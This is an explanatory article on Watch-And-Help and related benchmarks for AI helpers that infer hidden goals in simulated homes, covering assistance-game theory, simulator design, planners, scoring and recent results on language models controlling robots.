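# Watch-And-Help and later benchmarks for AI helpers in simulated homes

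## What household helping benchmarks test

A household helping benchmark tests how well an AI agent, a program that receives observations and chooses actions, helps someone with a chore in a simulated home. In most of these benchmarks, the agent does not know at the start what the other person wants done. *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first one, and by the end of 2024 researchers had built several more that keep its basic situation but change one part.

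Suppose someone setting a table takes two forks from a cabinet and walks off. To fetch the next thing, a helper has to work out how many people will eat, whether they will drink from water glasses or wine glasses, and which table they will sit at. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) allows one to three places, each with a plate, a fork and a glass; one of two kinds of glass; and either the kitchen table or the coffee table, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible goals. The two forks rule out the four goals with a single place, leaving eight, because the person may come back for a third fork. All eight need at least two plates, so the helper can safely fetch two and hand them to the person, who can carry them to the right table. If it fetched glasses now, it would have to guess which kind. In the full test, the helper cannot assume that the forks are going to a table, since loading the dishwasher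 is another of the chores. The five kinds of chore have 661 possible goals in total.

Other tests of household agents leave out this difficulty by telling the agent its goal. In ALFRED, a benchmark reviewed in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022), the agent receives an instruction such as "rinse the egg to put it in the microwave". It has to understand the sentence and carry out the steps in a workable order. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives two agents the same goal from the start, as a list of objects and where they belong. It is still hard for the agents to divide the work so that they don't search the same cupboards or both go after the last apple.

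A helper that isn't told the goal must still divide the work with the person, but it can also fail by guessing the goal wrong. An agent that follows instructions badly will mostly leave the chore unfinished, while a capable helper with the wrong idea of the goal can undo the person's work, for instance by moving a wine glass the person has just put on the table to the dishwasher. Watching for longer improves the helper's guess but leaves less of the chore to help with.

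People usually say part of what they want and leave the helper to infer the rest from what it sees. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that infers the goal from both actions and words, and that also counts the decision to speak or stay silent as evidence. The paper also describes a problem for any helper that reasons about joint behaviour. If the assistant has stood still so far and treats its own stillness as evidence about the goal, it may conclude that the person's goal needs no help and continue to stand still. The assistant can avoid this by treating its own actions as interventions, which change the world but carry no information about what the person wants.

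Puig and colleagues started from experiments with small children. *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) showed that 18-month-olds readily help others reach their goals in a variety of situations. In one, an adult accidentally dropped objects on the floor and could not reach them (Max Planck Society, *Baby's helping hands*, 2006). Warneken and Tomasello argue that such help requires both an understanding of the other person's goal and a motive to help. Of these two, the benchmarks test only the understanding. Their designers supply the motive by scoring the helper on how well the other agent's chore goes. The ICLR conference slides for *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021) list planning and coordination as the second requirement instead of motive.

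Helping benchmarks differ from most tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, because a system has to act on what it infers while the scene is still changing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) review 26 theory of mind tests in *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* and find that the early ones consist of static text, while the newer ones with video still lack online interaction. A system can pass these tests by answering questions about a scene.

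### Assistance games

The theory of helping an agent whose goal is hidden is older than the benchmarks. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of states, actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and rewards. In the paper's version, an agent picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list. The assistant sees the whole state and every action the agent takes, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant may pass.

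Each possible goal gives the assistant an ordinary planning problem, but the assistant doesn't know which one it faces. It therefore has to consider everything the agent has done so far, since any earlier action may reveal the goal. Fern and colleagues proved that this is hard in the worst case. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. But the proof relies on unusual cases in which the agent's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end, when it is too late to use the information. A household action such as taking two forks out of a cabinet reveals much more about the goal.

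*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) generalised the idea into what researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and one reward function, which only the human knows. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state s and a parameter θ that fixes what the human wants. The human sees θ, but the robot knows only how probable each value was before the draw. At every step, both players see the current state, choose an action, see what the other did and receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The robot's aim throughout is to maximise the human's reward, and it learns what the human wants as the game goes on. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, rather than start wanting coffee itself.

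Fern and colleagues model the person as part of the environment, behaving according to some fixed rule, whereas in an assistance game the person is a player and may choose to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In one case, θ is 0.49 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

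A human who looks only at the immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot expects this from anyone with θ below one half, so its average estimate of θ is 0.25 and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If both players instead take one of each to mean "I hardly care which", the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. Acting as an expert would act alone is therefore not always the best way to show a robot what one wants.

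By default, the main agent in *Watch-And-Help* is a program that plans for its own goal and reacts to whatever the helper changes. It never acts in order to inform the helper. When people played the main agent instead, Puig and colleagues told them to finish as fast as possible, which also left little room for teaching. In this respect the benchmark is closer to the model of Fern and colleagues, although in *Watch-And-Help* both agents act at the same time and much of the home is out of sight.

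### Terms for agents in a simulated home

*Watch-And-Help* calls the two agents Alice and Bob, while the slides and the 2023 follow-up call them the main agent and the helper agent. Either agent can run on a policy or a planner. A policy is a rule that takes what an agent has observed so far and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A neural network can learn a policy by trial and error. A planner uses a model of how actions change the world to search through possible sequences of actions before the agent takes the first one.

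Partial observability means that an agent sees only part of the home. In *Watch-And-Help*, an agent sees the objects in the room it is in, except those inside closed containers. For everything else, its planner keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities for where each object could be. Suppose a wine glass could be in a drawer, in the fridge, in a cabinet or on the counter, and the planner starts by giving each place a probability of one quarter. If the agent opens the cabinet and finds no glass, the probability for the cabinet drops to zero and the probability for each of the other three places rises to one third.

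The agent can receive what it sees as camera images or as a scene graph, which describes the home symbolically. Each object in the graph is a node with a class such as "plate", a number, and a physical state such as open or closed. Edges between nodes represent spatial relations, such as "plate 12 is on table 31". The designers write goals in the same form, as statements about which objects should end up where.

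The planner in *Watch-And-Help* uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose what to do next. Suppose the goal is to put two plates on the dinner table. The planner first samples one complete version of the home from its belief, so that every unseen object has a definite place. In Puig and colleagues' example, this version contains plates 12 and 52 and table 31, so the next subgoal could be to put either plate on table 31. These two options are the first branches of a tree, and each leads to further branches for the subgoals that could follow. The planner goes down one branch, simulates the rest of the chore (a rollout), scores the outcome, and uses the score to update the average of every branch it passed through. It then starts again from the top of the tree. The usual rule is to choose the branch with the highest total of its average score and a bonus that favors less-tried branches, c·√(ln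 N / n), where N counts all the simulations so far, n counts those that went down this branch, and c is the exploration coefficient. Suppose that after ten simulations plate 12 has an average of 0.70 from seven tries and plate 52 has an average of 0.60 from three. With c = 0.5 the totals are 0.99 and 1.04, so the planner tries plate 52 next, although its average is lower. With c = 0.1 the totals are 0.76 and 0.69, so it tries plate 12 again. When the simulations run out, the planner commits to the most promising branch.

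Two plates can be placed in only two orders, which can be compared without a tree search, but eight objects can be placed in 40,320 orders, so sampling becomes the practical choice. Plan quality then depends on the number of simulations, the length of the rollouts and the exploration coefficient. Puig and colleagues deliberately accept reasonable but suboptimal plans because they want the main agent to behave like a person.

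Two measures come up throughout. The success rate is the share of episodes (single runs of the test) in which the whole goal is complete before time runs out. The speedup is how much sooner the main agent finishes with help than alone. A speedup of 1 means that help halved the number of steps.

### The benchmarks from 2020 to 2024

Watch-And-Help has two stages: the helper watches one demonstration of a chore, then helps with the same chore in another apartment. Puig and colleagues removed the demonstration in 2023, so the helper has to infer the goal while the chore is under way. Zhang and colleagues' two tests give both agents the goal and let them send each other messages, so they mainly test cooperation and don't require goal inference. One of the two, ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport, runs on a different simulator, ThreeDWorld. *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC), by Du, Lyu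 and colleagues (2024), also uses ThreeDWorld, but it hides the goal from the helper again and gives the main agent physical limits, such as a wheelchair user's reach.

| Benchmark | Date | Source | Hidden from the helper | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help | 2020 | Puig and colleagues | The goal; other rooms and the contents of closed containers | One demonstration, then help in a different apartment |
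| Online Watch-And-Help | January 2023 | Puig and colleagues | The goal only; the whole home is visible | Inferring the goal and helping at the same time, with no demonstration |
| Communicative Watch-And-Help | July 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | Other rooms and the contents of closed containers; the goal is known | Messages in natural language, each costing one step |
| ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport | July 2023 | Zhang and colleagues | Whatever its own camera has not shown; the goal is known | First-person images, containers for carrying several objects, and messages that take time |
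| CHAIC | November 2024 | Du and colleagues | The goal, the main agent's physical limits, and whatever its own camera has not shown | Main agents with limited reach, strength or speed; outdoor scenes; emergencies |

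## Setting up a Watch-And-Help episode

Each task in Watch-And-Help consists of a goal, a recording of the main agent reaching that goal alone, and a second apartment where the main agent and the helper pursue the same goal together. In the Watch stage, the helper studies the recording. In the Help stage, both agents act at every step until they complete the goal or reach 250 steps.

### How the designers write a goal

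Puig and colleagues write a goal as a list of predicates with counts. For example, `ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1` means that two plates and one wine glass should be on the dinner table. The predicates refer to classes of objects, so any two plates in the apartment will do. Different goals for the same chore represent different tastes, such as a preference for wine glasses over water glasses.

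Watch-And-Help draws every goal from 30 predicates, sorted into five sets, one for each household activity. In the table, Alice is the main agent.

| Activity | Predicates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a dinner table | ON(x, dinnertable), where x is a plate, fork, water glass or wine glass | 4 |
| Put away groceries | IN(x, fridge), where x is a cupcake, pancake, pound cake, pudding, apple, juice or wine | 7 |
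| Prepare a meal | ON(x, dinnertable), where x is a coffee pot, cupcake, pancake, pound cake, pudding, apple, juice or wine | 8 |
| Wash dishes | IN(x, dishwasher), where x is a plate, fork, water glass or wine glass | 4 |
| Read a book | HOLD(Alice, book); SIT(Alice, sofa); ON(x, coffeetable), where x is a cupcake, pudding, apple, juice or wine | 7 |

The sets share most of their objects. Apart from the book, only the coffee pot has a single possible destination. A cupcake may belong in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table, so a helper learns little about the chore from seeing the main agent pick one up, and much more from seeing where the agent puts it down. If the helper can assume that the goal comes from a single activity, seeing an apple put on the dinner table narrows the 30 possible predicates to eight, and seeing a plate put there narrows them to four.

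The helper cannot satisfy HOLD(Alice, book) or SIT(Alice, sofa) itself. Suppose Alice, the main agent, wants to sit on the sofa with a book and have an apple and some juice on the coffee table. The helper can bring the apple and the juice, and it can open the cabinet containing the book so that the main agent finds it sooner. But the episode cannot end until the main agent has picked up the book and sat on the sofa. All the predicates must also hold at the same moment, so if the main agent sits down while the juice is still missing, it has to get up again unless the helper brings the juice.

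Each goal has two to eight predicates. This limit probably applies to different predicates, so two plates would count as one. The designers use the word both ways, but a sample goal in Puig and colleagues' conference slides has three plates, three forks and three glasses, which is nine objects but only three different predicates. The slides' sample goal for groceries also includes CLOSED(Fridge), which isn't in the paper's list of predicates. The main agent closes containers because its planner has a separate rule for that. The paper has five activities, but the released code can also generate a sixth, watching television.

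The count in a goal could mean "exactly" or "at least". If both agents bring a wine glass, for example, the table could have two when the goal requires one. In the paper, an episode succeeds once all the predicates are satisfied, but Puig and colleagues don't specify there or in the code's README whether a surplus object breaks a goal. The planner's design suggests that it doesn't. The main agent chooses its next subgoal from the unmet predicates, and none of the 30 predicates involves taking something off a table. If the second wine glass broke the goal, the main agent would have no subgoal that could fix this, and the episode would run to the time limit unless the helper removed the extra glass.

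If "at least" is the right reading, a helper that is unsure how many people will eat can bring three of everything. Fetching the extra objects would take more steps but would not stop it from meeting the goal, unless another part of the goal needed them. In a real home, someone would have to put the extra plates back.

### One goal in two apartments

For example, the goal might be to put two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. The designers choose an apartment, set the objects' starting positions, and have the planner control the main agent as it performs the task alone. They record the state and the main agent's action at every step.

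Suppose the plates in this apartment are in a kitchen cabinet and the wine glass is in the living room. The main agent has a goal but no information about where the objects are. It opens a drawer, finds only forks and closes it. Then it opens the cabinet, carries the plates to the table, searches the living room and comes back with the glass. The recording ends when the glass is on the table.

The helper has to separate the goal from the search. The drawer was only a place to look, and the forks in it have nothing to do with the goal. The recording helps because it always shows a success, so every predicate in the goal holds in the last scene. But that scene may also contain things the main agent never touched, such as an apple that was on the table from the start.

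The helper uses the recording to estimate a count for each of the 30 predicates. A perfect estimate here would be two for plates on the dinner table, one for wine glasses on the dinner table and zero for the other 28.

The designers then place both agents in a different apartment with a random starting state. Suppose the plates are now in the living room and the wine glass is in a kitchen cabinet. Neither agent knows this. The main agent starts searching the kitchen while the helper goes to the living room, finds a plate and brings it to the table. The main agent makes a new plan at every step from what it currently sees, so when it sees the plate on the table, it looks for only one more plate. Either agent can deliver an object. The episode ends successfully as soon as all three objects are on the table. If fewer than three are there after 250 steps, the episode is a failure.

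A helper that infers the wrong goal may still be of some use, or it may work against the main agent. If it mistook the wine glass for a water glass, it would still bring the plates, which are part of the true goal, but it would waste some steps on a water glass while the main agent fetched the wine glass alone. If it instead concluded that the chore was washing dishes, it would carry the plates to the dishwasher, and the main agent would have to take them out again.

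### Training and test data

The training set has 1,011 tasks. During training, the helper is given the main agent's true goal, so a model that predicts goals from recordings can be trained on the correct answers. Puig and colleagues provide another 5,303 demonstrations, without a Help stage, for training this model.

The designers train goal inference and helping separately. A helper that learns by trial and error always receives the true goal during training, so it doesn't need a recording. In the released data, the training tasks for the Help stage are independent of the demonstrations, and only the test tasks match them. A learned helper therefore never practises with a wrong goal. It first has to act on an imperfect guess during the test, when the recording is its only information about what the main agent wants.

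The two test sets, test-1 and test-2, have 100 tasks each. Their goals use the same list of 30 predicates as the training goals, but in combinations that do not occur in training. In test-1, as in training, all the predicates in a goal belong to one activity. In test-2 they come from two activities, so the main agent may want to put groceries in the fridge and also load the dishwasher. Watch-And-Help runs each test task five times with different random seeds and reports the average, for a total of 500 runs per test set for each helper.

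The simulator has seven apartments. Five are used for all the demonstrations and for training in the Help stage, and the other two are used only for testing in that stage. Watch-And-Help creates each test task by taking the goal of a test demonstration and setting it up again in a new apartment.

### What the change of apartment rules out

The main agent's goal carries over to the second apartment, but a helper that copied the demonstrated actions would fail there. An action such as "grab 12" refers to one particular object, and in another home that number may belong to a different object or to none. The route from the cabinet to the table is also different, and the plates may no longer be in a cabinet.

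The Help stage uses two new apartments for the test, so a learned helper also cannot rely on a memorised floor plan there. The test demonstrations, however, take place in the same five apartments as the training demonstrations, so the benchmark tests whether goal inference works for new goals but not in new homes. Two floor plans are also very few for testing a helper. If one of them suits a helper's way of dividing the work, 500 runs would not be enough to tell that it would do worse elsewhere.

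A model can still learn which predicates tend to occur together. In training, a goal that includes putting plates on the dinner table never includes putting anything in the fridge. Once a recording shows one plate reaching the table, a model can therefore set the counts for 26 predicates to zero without using the rest of the recording. This shortcut always works in test-1 but fails in test-2 whenever the main agent sets the table and then puts the groceries away. Puig and colleagues found that goal inference was less accurate on test-2 and concluded that their model had overfitted to the combinations in the training data.

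Such regularities are useful in a real home, where someone who puts out plates will usually want forks as well. They become a problem when a model relies on them over the demonstration, for instance by ignoring a carton of juice that the main agent has just put in the fridge. Test-1 alone could not distinguish a model that uses the details of the demonstration from one that recognises the activity and fills in the rest from these regularities, at least for the choice of activity. The model still has to get the exact counts from the demonstration, because a table for two and a table for three use the same predicates.

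Liu and colleagues describe the Help stage as a way to verify through collaboration what the helper understood in the Watch stage. The check is indirect because a helper may know the goal perfectly and still get in the main agent's way, or guess half of it and save many steps by finding the plates early. The designers therefore also score the guesses separately, and they give some helpers the true goal to see how much of the lost performance comes from bad guesses.

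The two-stage design also assumes that the main agent has exactly the same goal in both stages. Someone who set the table for two yesterday may have a guest today, and a helper that relies only on yesterday's recording will set too few places. The first helpers for the benchmark relied only on the recording, although the rules also let a helper watch the main agent during the Help stage whenever the two are in the same room. If the main agent takes a glass back out of the dishwasher, for example, the helper has probably misunderstood the goal.

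In Online Watch-And-Help, the helper has no earlier recording to rely on, which Puig and colleagues consider closer to what a robot would have to do in a real home. Two sets of recordings of the main agent working alone, one of 6,000 episodes and one of 300, are still used to train a model to judge which goals are likely given what has changed in the home so far. Researchers still use this version. *MindZero* (2026) presents a way to train models, without labelled examples, to infer what people want, and tests it on Online Watch-And-Help, again with different apartments for training and testing.

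## Choosing between symbolic and physical simulation

Watch-And-Help runs on VirtualHome-Social, a symbolic simulator that stores a home as a set of facts, such as "plate 12 is in the cabinet", and changes those facts by rule when an agent acts. ThreeDWorld, the simulator behind the transport tasks, computes how solid objects move, collide and fall. The choice of simulator determines how long an action takes, and therefore how to interpret a speedup. It also determines how often a helper fails for reasons unrelated to helping.

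### VirtualHome

*VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018) aimed to describe chores completely enough for a robot to carry them out. People leave out obvious steps when they explain a chore. Someone who says to switch on the television and watch it from the sofa doesn't mention picking up the remote control or sitting down. *VirtualHome* therefore represents each activity as a program, a sequence of atomic actions. Each step has an action, the class of the object and a number for the particular object, as in `[SwitchOn] <TELEVISION> (1)`. The number shows when a later step, such as watching television 1, involves the same object.

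Online workers described chores in words and then translated them into programs, using an interface adapted from Scratch, a programming language for children. The final collection has 2,821 programs with an average of 11.6 steps. Other workers checked 100 of them and rated 64% as complete. Another 28% lacked a minor step, and 8% lacked an important one, such as filling a glass before drinking from it.

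The simulator runs these programs in the Unity game engine. It has to match each object in the program to one in the home. For example, if the program involves switching on a computer and typing, the character should use the keyboard next to that computer, not one in another room. A path planner then steers the character around the furniture. Inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that bring a hand to a given point, produces the reaching movement. The first version of the simulator supported the 12 most frequent actions, and a single character acted at a time, with full information about the home.

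### VirtualHome-Social

Puig and colleagues extended the simulator for Watch-And-Help so that several agents can act at once, each with its own partial view. Agents can receive camera images with colour and depth, but the first helpers all used the scene graph. An agent can only use a command such as "grab 3" on an object it can see, so the list of available commands changes at every step, with 167 entries on average. An agent walking towards something moves at most one metre per step.

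Suppose an agent wants to put plate 12 on dinner table 31. The plate is in a closed cabinet four metres away, and the table is six metres beyond the cabinet. The agent walks for four steps, opens the cabinet and sends the command "grab 12". This has three parts:

1. **Precondition check.** The plate has to be visible and within reach. If the agent had not opened the cabinet, the plate would be out of sight and the simulator would not execute the command.
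2. **Graph update.** The edge between the plate and the cabinet disappears, and a new edge connects the plate to the agent.
3. **Animation.** The character reaches out and the plate moves with its hand. The fingers don't need to grip anything.

The agent then closes the cabinet, walks six steps and puts the plate down. The graph now contains ON(12, 31), which satisfies the goal predicate `ON(plate, dinnertable):1`. The chore took 14 steps, ten of them walking.

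Bodies still take up space in this simulator. Puig and colleagues found that the helper sometimes blocked the main agent by accident, because its planner chose a destination but not a path. However, the simulator does not model contact strictly. In the 2018 version, a carried object sometimes passed partly through the character's body.

### ThreeDWorld and the Transport Challenge

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) wanted a test that simulates the physics of picking something up. Their paper, *The ThreeDWorld Transport Challenge*, contrasts this with VirtualHome, where a nearby object simply "attaches" to the agent. ThreeDWorld uses rigid-body physics, which treats objects as solid bodies that can push each other, tip over and fall.

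In the challenge, a single robot has to find six to eight objects in a house and bring them to one piece of furniture, such as a bed, within 1,000 steps. The robot has wheels and two arms that end in magnets. It can carry one object per arm, or more if it finds a container. Each room has a 25% chance of holding a container, so the robot has to weigh the time spent looking for one against the trips it would save.

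The robot receives a first-person colour image, a depth image with the distance to each point, and a mask that shows which object each pixel belongs to. The mask comes from the simulator and is always correct. The robot can move forward by half a metre, turn by 15 degrees, go to an object and grasp it, put an object into a container, or drop what it holds. These commands still do not give control of individual joints, because Gan and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to work on planning without first solving arm control.

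The closest match to the plate example is carrying a bowl to a table. The robot starts with an empty map. With each depth image it fills in part of a floor grid with 25-centimetre squares, and with each mask it marks any bowl, table or container it sees. A simple planner drives to a random unexplored spot, updates the map and repeats this until the bowl comes into view. Covering ten metres takes 20 moves, and every right-angle turn takes another six. After that, several things can go wrong that cannot go wrong in VirtualHome-Social once a command is valid:

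- A piece of furniture blocks the direct path to the bowl, so the attempt to grasp it fails.
- The robot stops where its arm cannot reach the bowl and has to move closer and try again.
- It overshoots the bowl.
- On the way to the table it hits something heavy and drops the bowl, or a container with everything in it. It then has to find the objects and pick them up again.

After each action, the simulator returns one of 18 status codes, indicating, for example, that the target is too far away or that the robot has hit an obstacle. The robot can use the code to decide what to try next.

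The best planner, which had learned where to look, delivered 52% of the objects. Planners that drove to random unexplored spots delivered 50%. A mixed system, in which a planner chose the subgoals but a learned policy made each exploratory move, delivered 33% and often hit obstacles and failed to grasp objects. A neural network that learned the whole task by trial and error delivered 12%.

The Transport Challenge is harder than Watch-And-Help in some ways, but its robot never has to search closed cupboards because the challenge has no command for opening things. Such searches can take up much of a Watch-And-Help episode.

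### ThreeDWorld Multi-Agent Transport

Zhang and colleagues turned the challenge into a task for two agents with humanoid bodies. The test set has 24 episodes, with two food tasks (involving items such as apples and burgers) and two "stuff" tasks (pens, lighters and purses, for example) in each of six scenes. Every episode has ten target objects and two to five containers, each with room for three objects. An agent with a full container in one hand can carry a fourth object in the other. The score is the transport rate, the share of target objects delivered within 3,000 frames.

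A frame is one tick of the simulation, and every action lasts several frames. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent set off for a plastic basket at frame 585 and started its next action at frame 880, so fetching the basket used about a tenth of the episode. Putting each object into the basket took only 24 to 40 frames. A poor decision about where to go therefore wastes far more time than one about what to do on arrival.

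### How perception changes the scores

Zhang and colleagues ran the same planners with different kinds of input, so their results help show how much perception matters. In Communicative Watch-And-Help, a planner working alone needed an average of 111 steps with the scene graph and 141 with camera images, or 27% more. The camera's narrow view is a more likely cause than recognition errors, because the image mode also supplies correct object masks. The graph covers the whole room at once, except inside closed containers. The camera covers only 60 degrees and each 30-degree turn takes a step, so looking all the way round a room can take ten steps.

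Help also saved a smaller share of the steps with camera input. Adding a second planner cut steps by 33% with the graph, from 111 to 75, but by only 26% with images, from 141 to 103. A benchmark that uses scene graphs may therefore overstate how much time the same helper would save if it had to rely on camera images. These averages come from only ten tasks, with five runs each for the planners.

In Multi-Agent Transport, Zhang and colleagues compared true and learned object recognition. For the learned version, they trained a neural network on 53,000 images from the training scenes to outline and label objects.

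| Planners and objects | Transport rate with true masks | Transport rate with learned recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One planner, food | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| One planner, stuff | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| One planner, all tasks | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Two planners, all tasks | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Most of the loss is on "stuff", probably because objects such as pens and lighters cover few pixels in the image. The loss is also twice as large for two planners as for one, possibly because two agents get through most of the easy objects before time runs out, so the remaining objects are more often ones that neither has recognised.

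### What each simulator can support

VirtualHome-Social is fast enough for large experiments. A single process runs ten actions per second, so an episode that reaches the 250-step limit takes about 25 seconds, and the 500 runs on one Watch-And-Help test set take at most three and a half hours. ThreeDWorld computes movement and contact throughout every half-metre move, so each episode takes more computation.

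Results are also easier to repeat in a symbolic simulator. A valid grab always changes the graph in the same way, so two runs differ only because of the starting positions and the agents' choices. In a physical simulator, a slight change in a robot's angle of approach can make it clip a chair and drop its load. Researchers then need more episodes to tell whether a helper is better or just luckier, and 24 episodes is a small sample for that comparison.

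A symbolic simulator is therefore better for comparing how well helpers infer goals and divide the work. It can't be used to estimate how many minutes a helper would save in a real home, because picking up a plate takes as long in the simulation as walking a metre. The simulation also waits for the helper's next command, so a helper that takes ten seconds to decide gets the same score as one that takes a tenth of a second. In a real kitchen, the person would have carried on without the slower helper.

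ThreeDWorld can test whether a plan still works with a narrow camera view, long walks and unreliable recognition. But a low score there has more possible causes than one on scene graphs. Without Zhang and colleagues' runs with true masks, readers could easily have blamed the planner for objects that the recognition network missed. For a benchmark about hidden goals, it makes sense to compare many helpers on scene graphs first and then rerun the best ones with camera images.

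### Language models and low-level control

Abstract commands such as "grab" were also practical, because the agents needed them. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues removed the part of their language agent that turned a plan such as "go grasp the apple" into individual moves. The language model then had to choose every move itself, and it struggled to finish any task.

In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave language models control of a simulated robot arm in *Claude plays robotics*. After each movement, the model received new images and chose the gripper's next motion. On kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, even though the simulation paused while the model chose each motion. The models did far better when they supervised a pretrained controller that turned images and an instruction into arm movements. Pausing mattered most for legged robots,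 which would need about 83 commands per second to stay upright, while the models produced fewer than one.

Newer models did much better in November, in a test with a different robot and control method. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and industrial tasks in which models write and run code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only its notes and code for the ten scored episodes, which took place in new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model reached the goal in every episode of the navigation task. But together, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

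In VirtualHome-Social, putting a plate in an open dishwasher takes one command, which succeeds whenever it is valid. If helpers in Watch-And-Help had to load the dishwasher with simulated hands, almost all would fail at washing dishes, however well they had inferred the goal, so their scores would show very little about goal inference. This is now the main argument for using abstract commands to handle objects. It doesn't apply to walking, because current models can reliably walk a humanoid to a target. A benchmark could therefore include realistic walking without hiding the differences between helpers.

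The argument may soon stop holding for handling objects too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot benchmarks. In August 2026, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks, and three months later it did so on 43% of them. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, ahead of systems designed for robots. However, robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

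Some real robots now use abstract commands too. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected GPT Astra to a humanoid through a library of skills for navigation, picking things up and opening drawers. In a kitchen it had not seen before, the robot gathered coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. The skills are similar to VirtualHome's walk, grab and open, but they can fail, and the model then uses the reported outcome to choose its next action.

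A preset list of actions can also limit a model's performance. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts on a harder test when it controlled the arms from what it saw, but in only 25% on a simpler test when it chose preset motions from text descriptions. This is weak evidence against abstract commands in general, because the two tests were different and the article appeared on the blog of Toloka, a company that sells training data. But it suggests that results depend on which actions the designers offer and how they describe them.

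VirtualHome-Social could model a robot like HomeBody more closely without simulating fingers. Its designers could make valid grabs fail at a rate measured on real robots and have the simulator return the reason, as the Transport Challenge does with its status codes. If a helper failed to grab a plate, it would then have to notice that the plate was still in the cabinet and decide whether to try again or leave it to the main agent.

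## Scripting the person to be helped

In the standard version of Watch-And-Help, a program plays the person who needs help. One way to build such a program is to train it on recordings of people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this for a cooking game based on Overcooked. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes the method, which is called behaviour cloning. A model takes the state of the game and gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of the action the person chose. For each of four kitchens, the researchers had about 30 recorded games between two people.

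Puig and colleagues wrote a planner instead of training an agent to imitate people, because they expected imitation to be unreliable on complex tasks in a home that is mostly out of sight. An Overcooked player sees the whole kitchen and has only a few possible actions, while an agent in VirtualHome-Social has many more and spends much of its time searching. A small mistake can put an imitator in a situation that none of the recorded people were in, where it has no example to follow. A planner can work towards the goal from any situation.

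### One step of the planner

Suppose the main agent wants a wine glass and a plate on dinner table 31. It can see plate 12 on the counter, but the only wine glass, number 7, is in one of four closed cabinets. At each step, the planner does the following:

1. It updates its belief. The agent knows that the home contains a wine glass but not where. It hasn't opened any cabinets yet, so each has a probability of one quarter.
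2. It samples one complete version of the home from this belief. In this version, the glass is in cabinet 4.
3. It searches over subgoals. Two are unmet and possible in the sampled home, ON(7, 31) and ON(12, 31). The tree search simulates both orders and picks the glass first.
4. It searches backwards for actions, a method called regression planning. To put the glass on the table, the agent must be holding it. To grab it, the agent needs cabinet 4 to be open, and to open the cabinet, it has to stand next to it. Walking to cabinet 4 is a command the agent can give now, so the search ends there.
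5. It executes only the first action, which moves the agent one metre towards cabinet 4. Then it starts again.

Regression planning searches backwards from the goal and considers only actions that bring about something the plan still needs. This greatly reduces the search, because 167 commands at each step allow about 130 billion sequences of five commands, and almost none of them put a glass on a table. The planner takes 0.05 seconds on average to replan.

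The planner keeps its sampled location for the glass until an observation contradicts it. If it drew a new location at every step, it would pick a different cabinet three times out of four, and the agent would wander around the kitchen. When the agent opens cabinet 4 and finds only an apple, the planner samples a new location from the other three cabinets. With four equally likely cabinets, the agent opens 2.5 on average to find the glass.

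No goal in the paper's list requires a closed cabinet, and closing one takes a step, so the tree search alone would leave open every door the agent had opened. Puig and colleagues added a rule that the agent closes a container if it holds nothing relevant to the goal, or once the agent has finished taking things out or putting them in. They found that this made the agent behave more like a person at home.

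The number of simulations, the length of the rollouts and the exploration coefficient limit how rational the agent is. For example, shorter rollouts leave out the later part of a long chore. Whatever the settings, the agent plans as if the sampled home were the real one, so it may walk past a closed cabinet to reach the one that holds the glass in the sample. A person would probably check the nearer cabinet first.

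### How closely the planner matches people

Puig and colleagues compared the planner with people on 30 test tasks without a helper. Eight raters each watched 15 videos of a character doing a chore alone, controlled by either the planner or a person. The raters knew the character's goal and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it behaved like a human with that goal. The researchers told them to judge the choice of actions and ignore the animation. The planner's videos averaged 3.38 and the people's 3.72, but the difference was not significant (p = .19).

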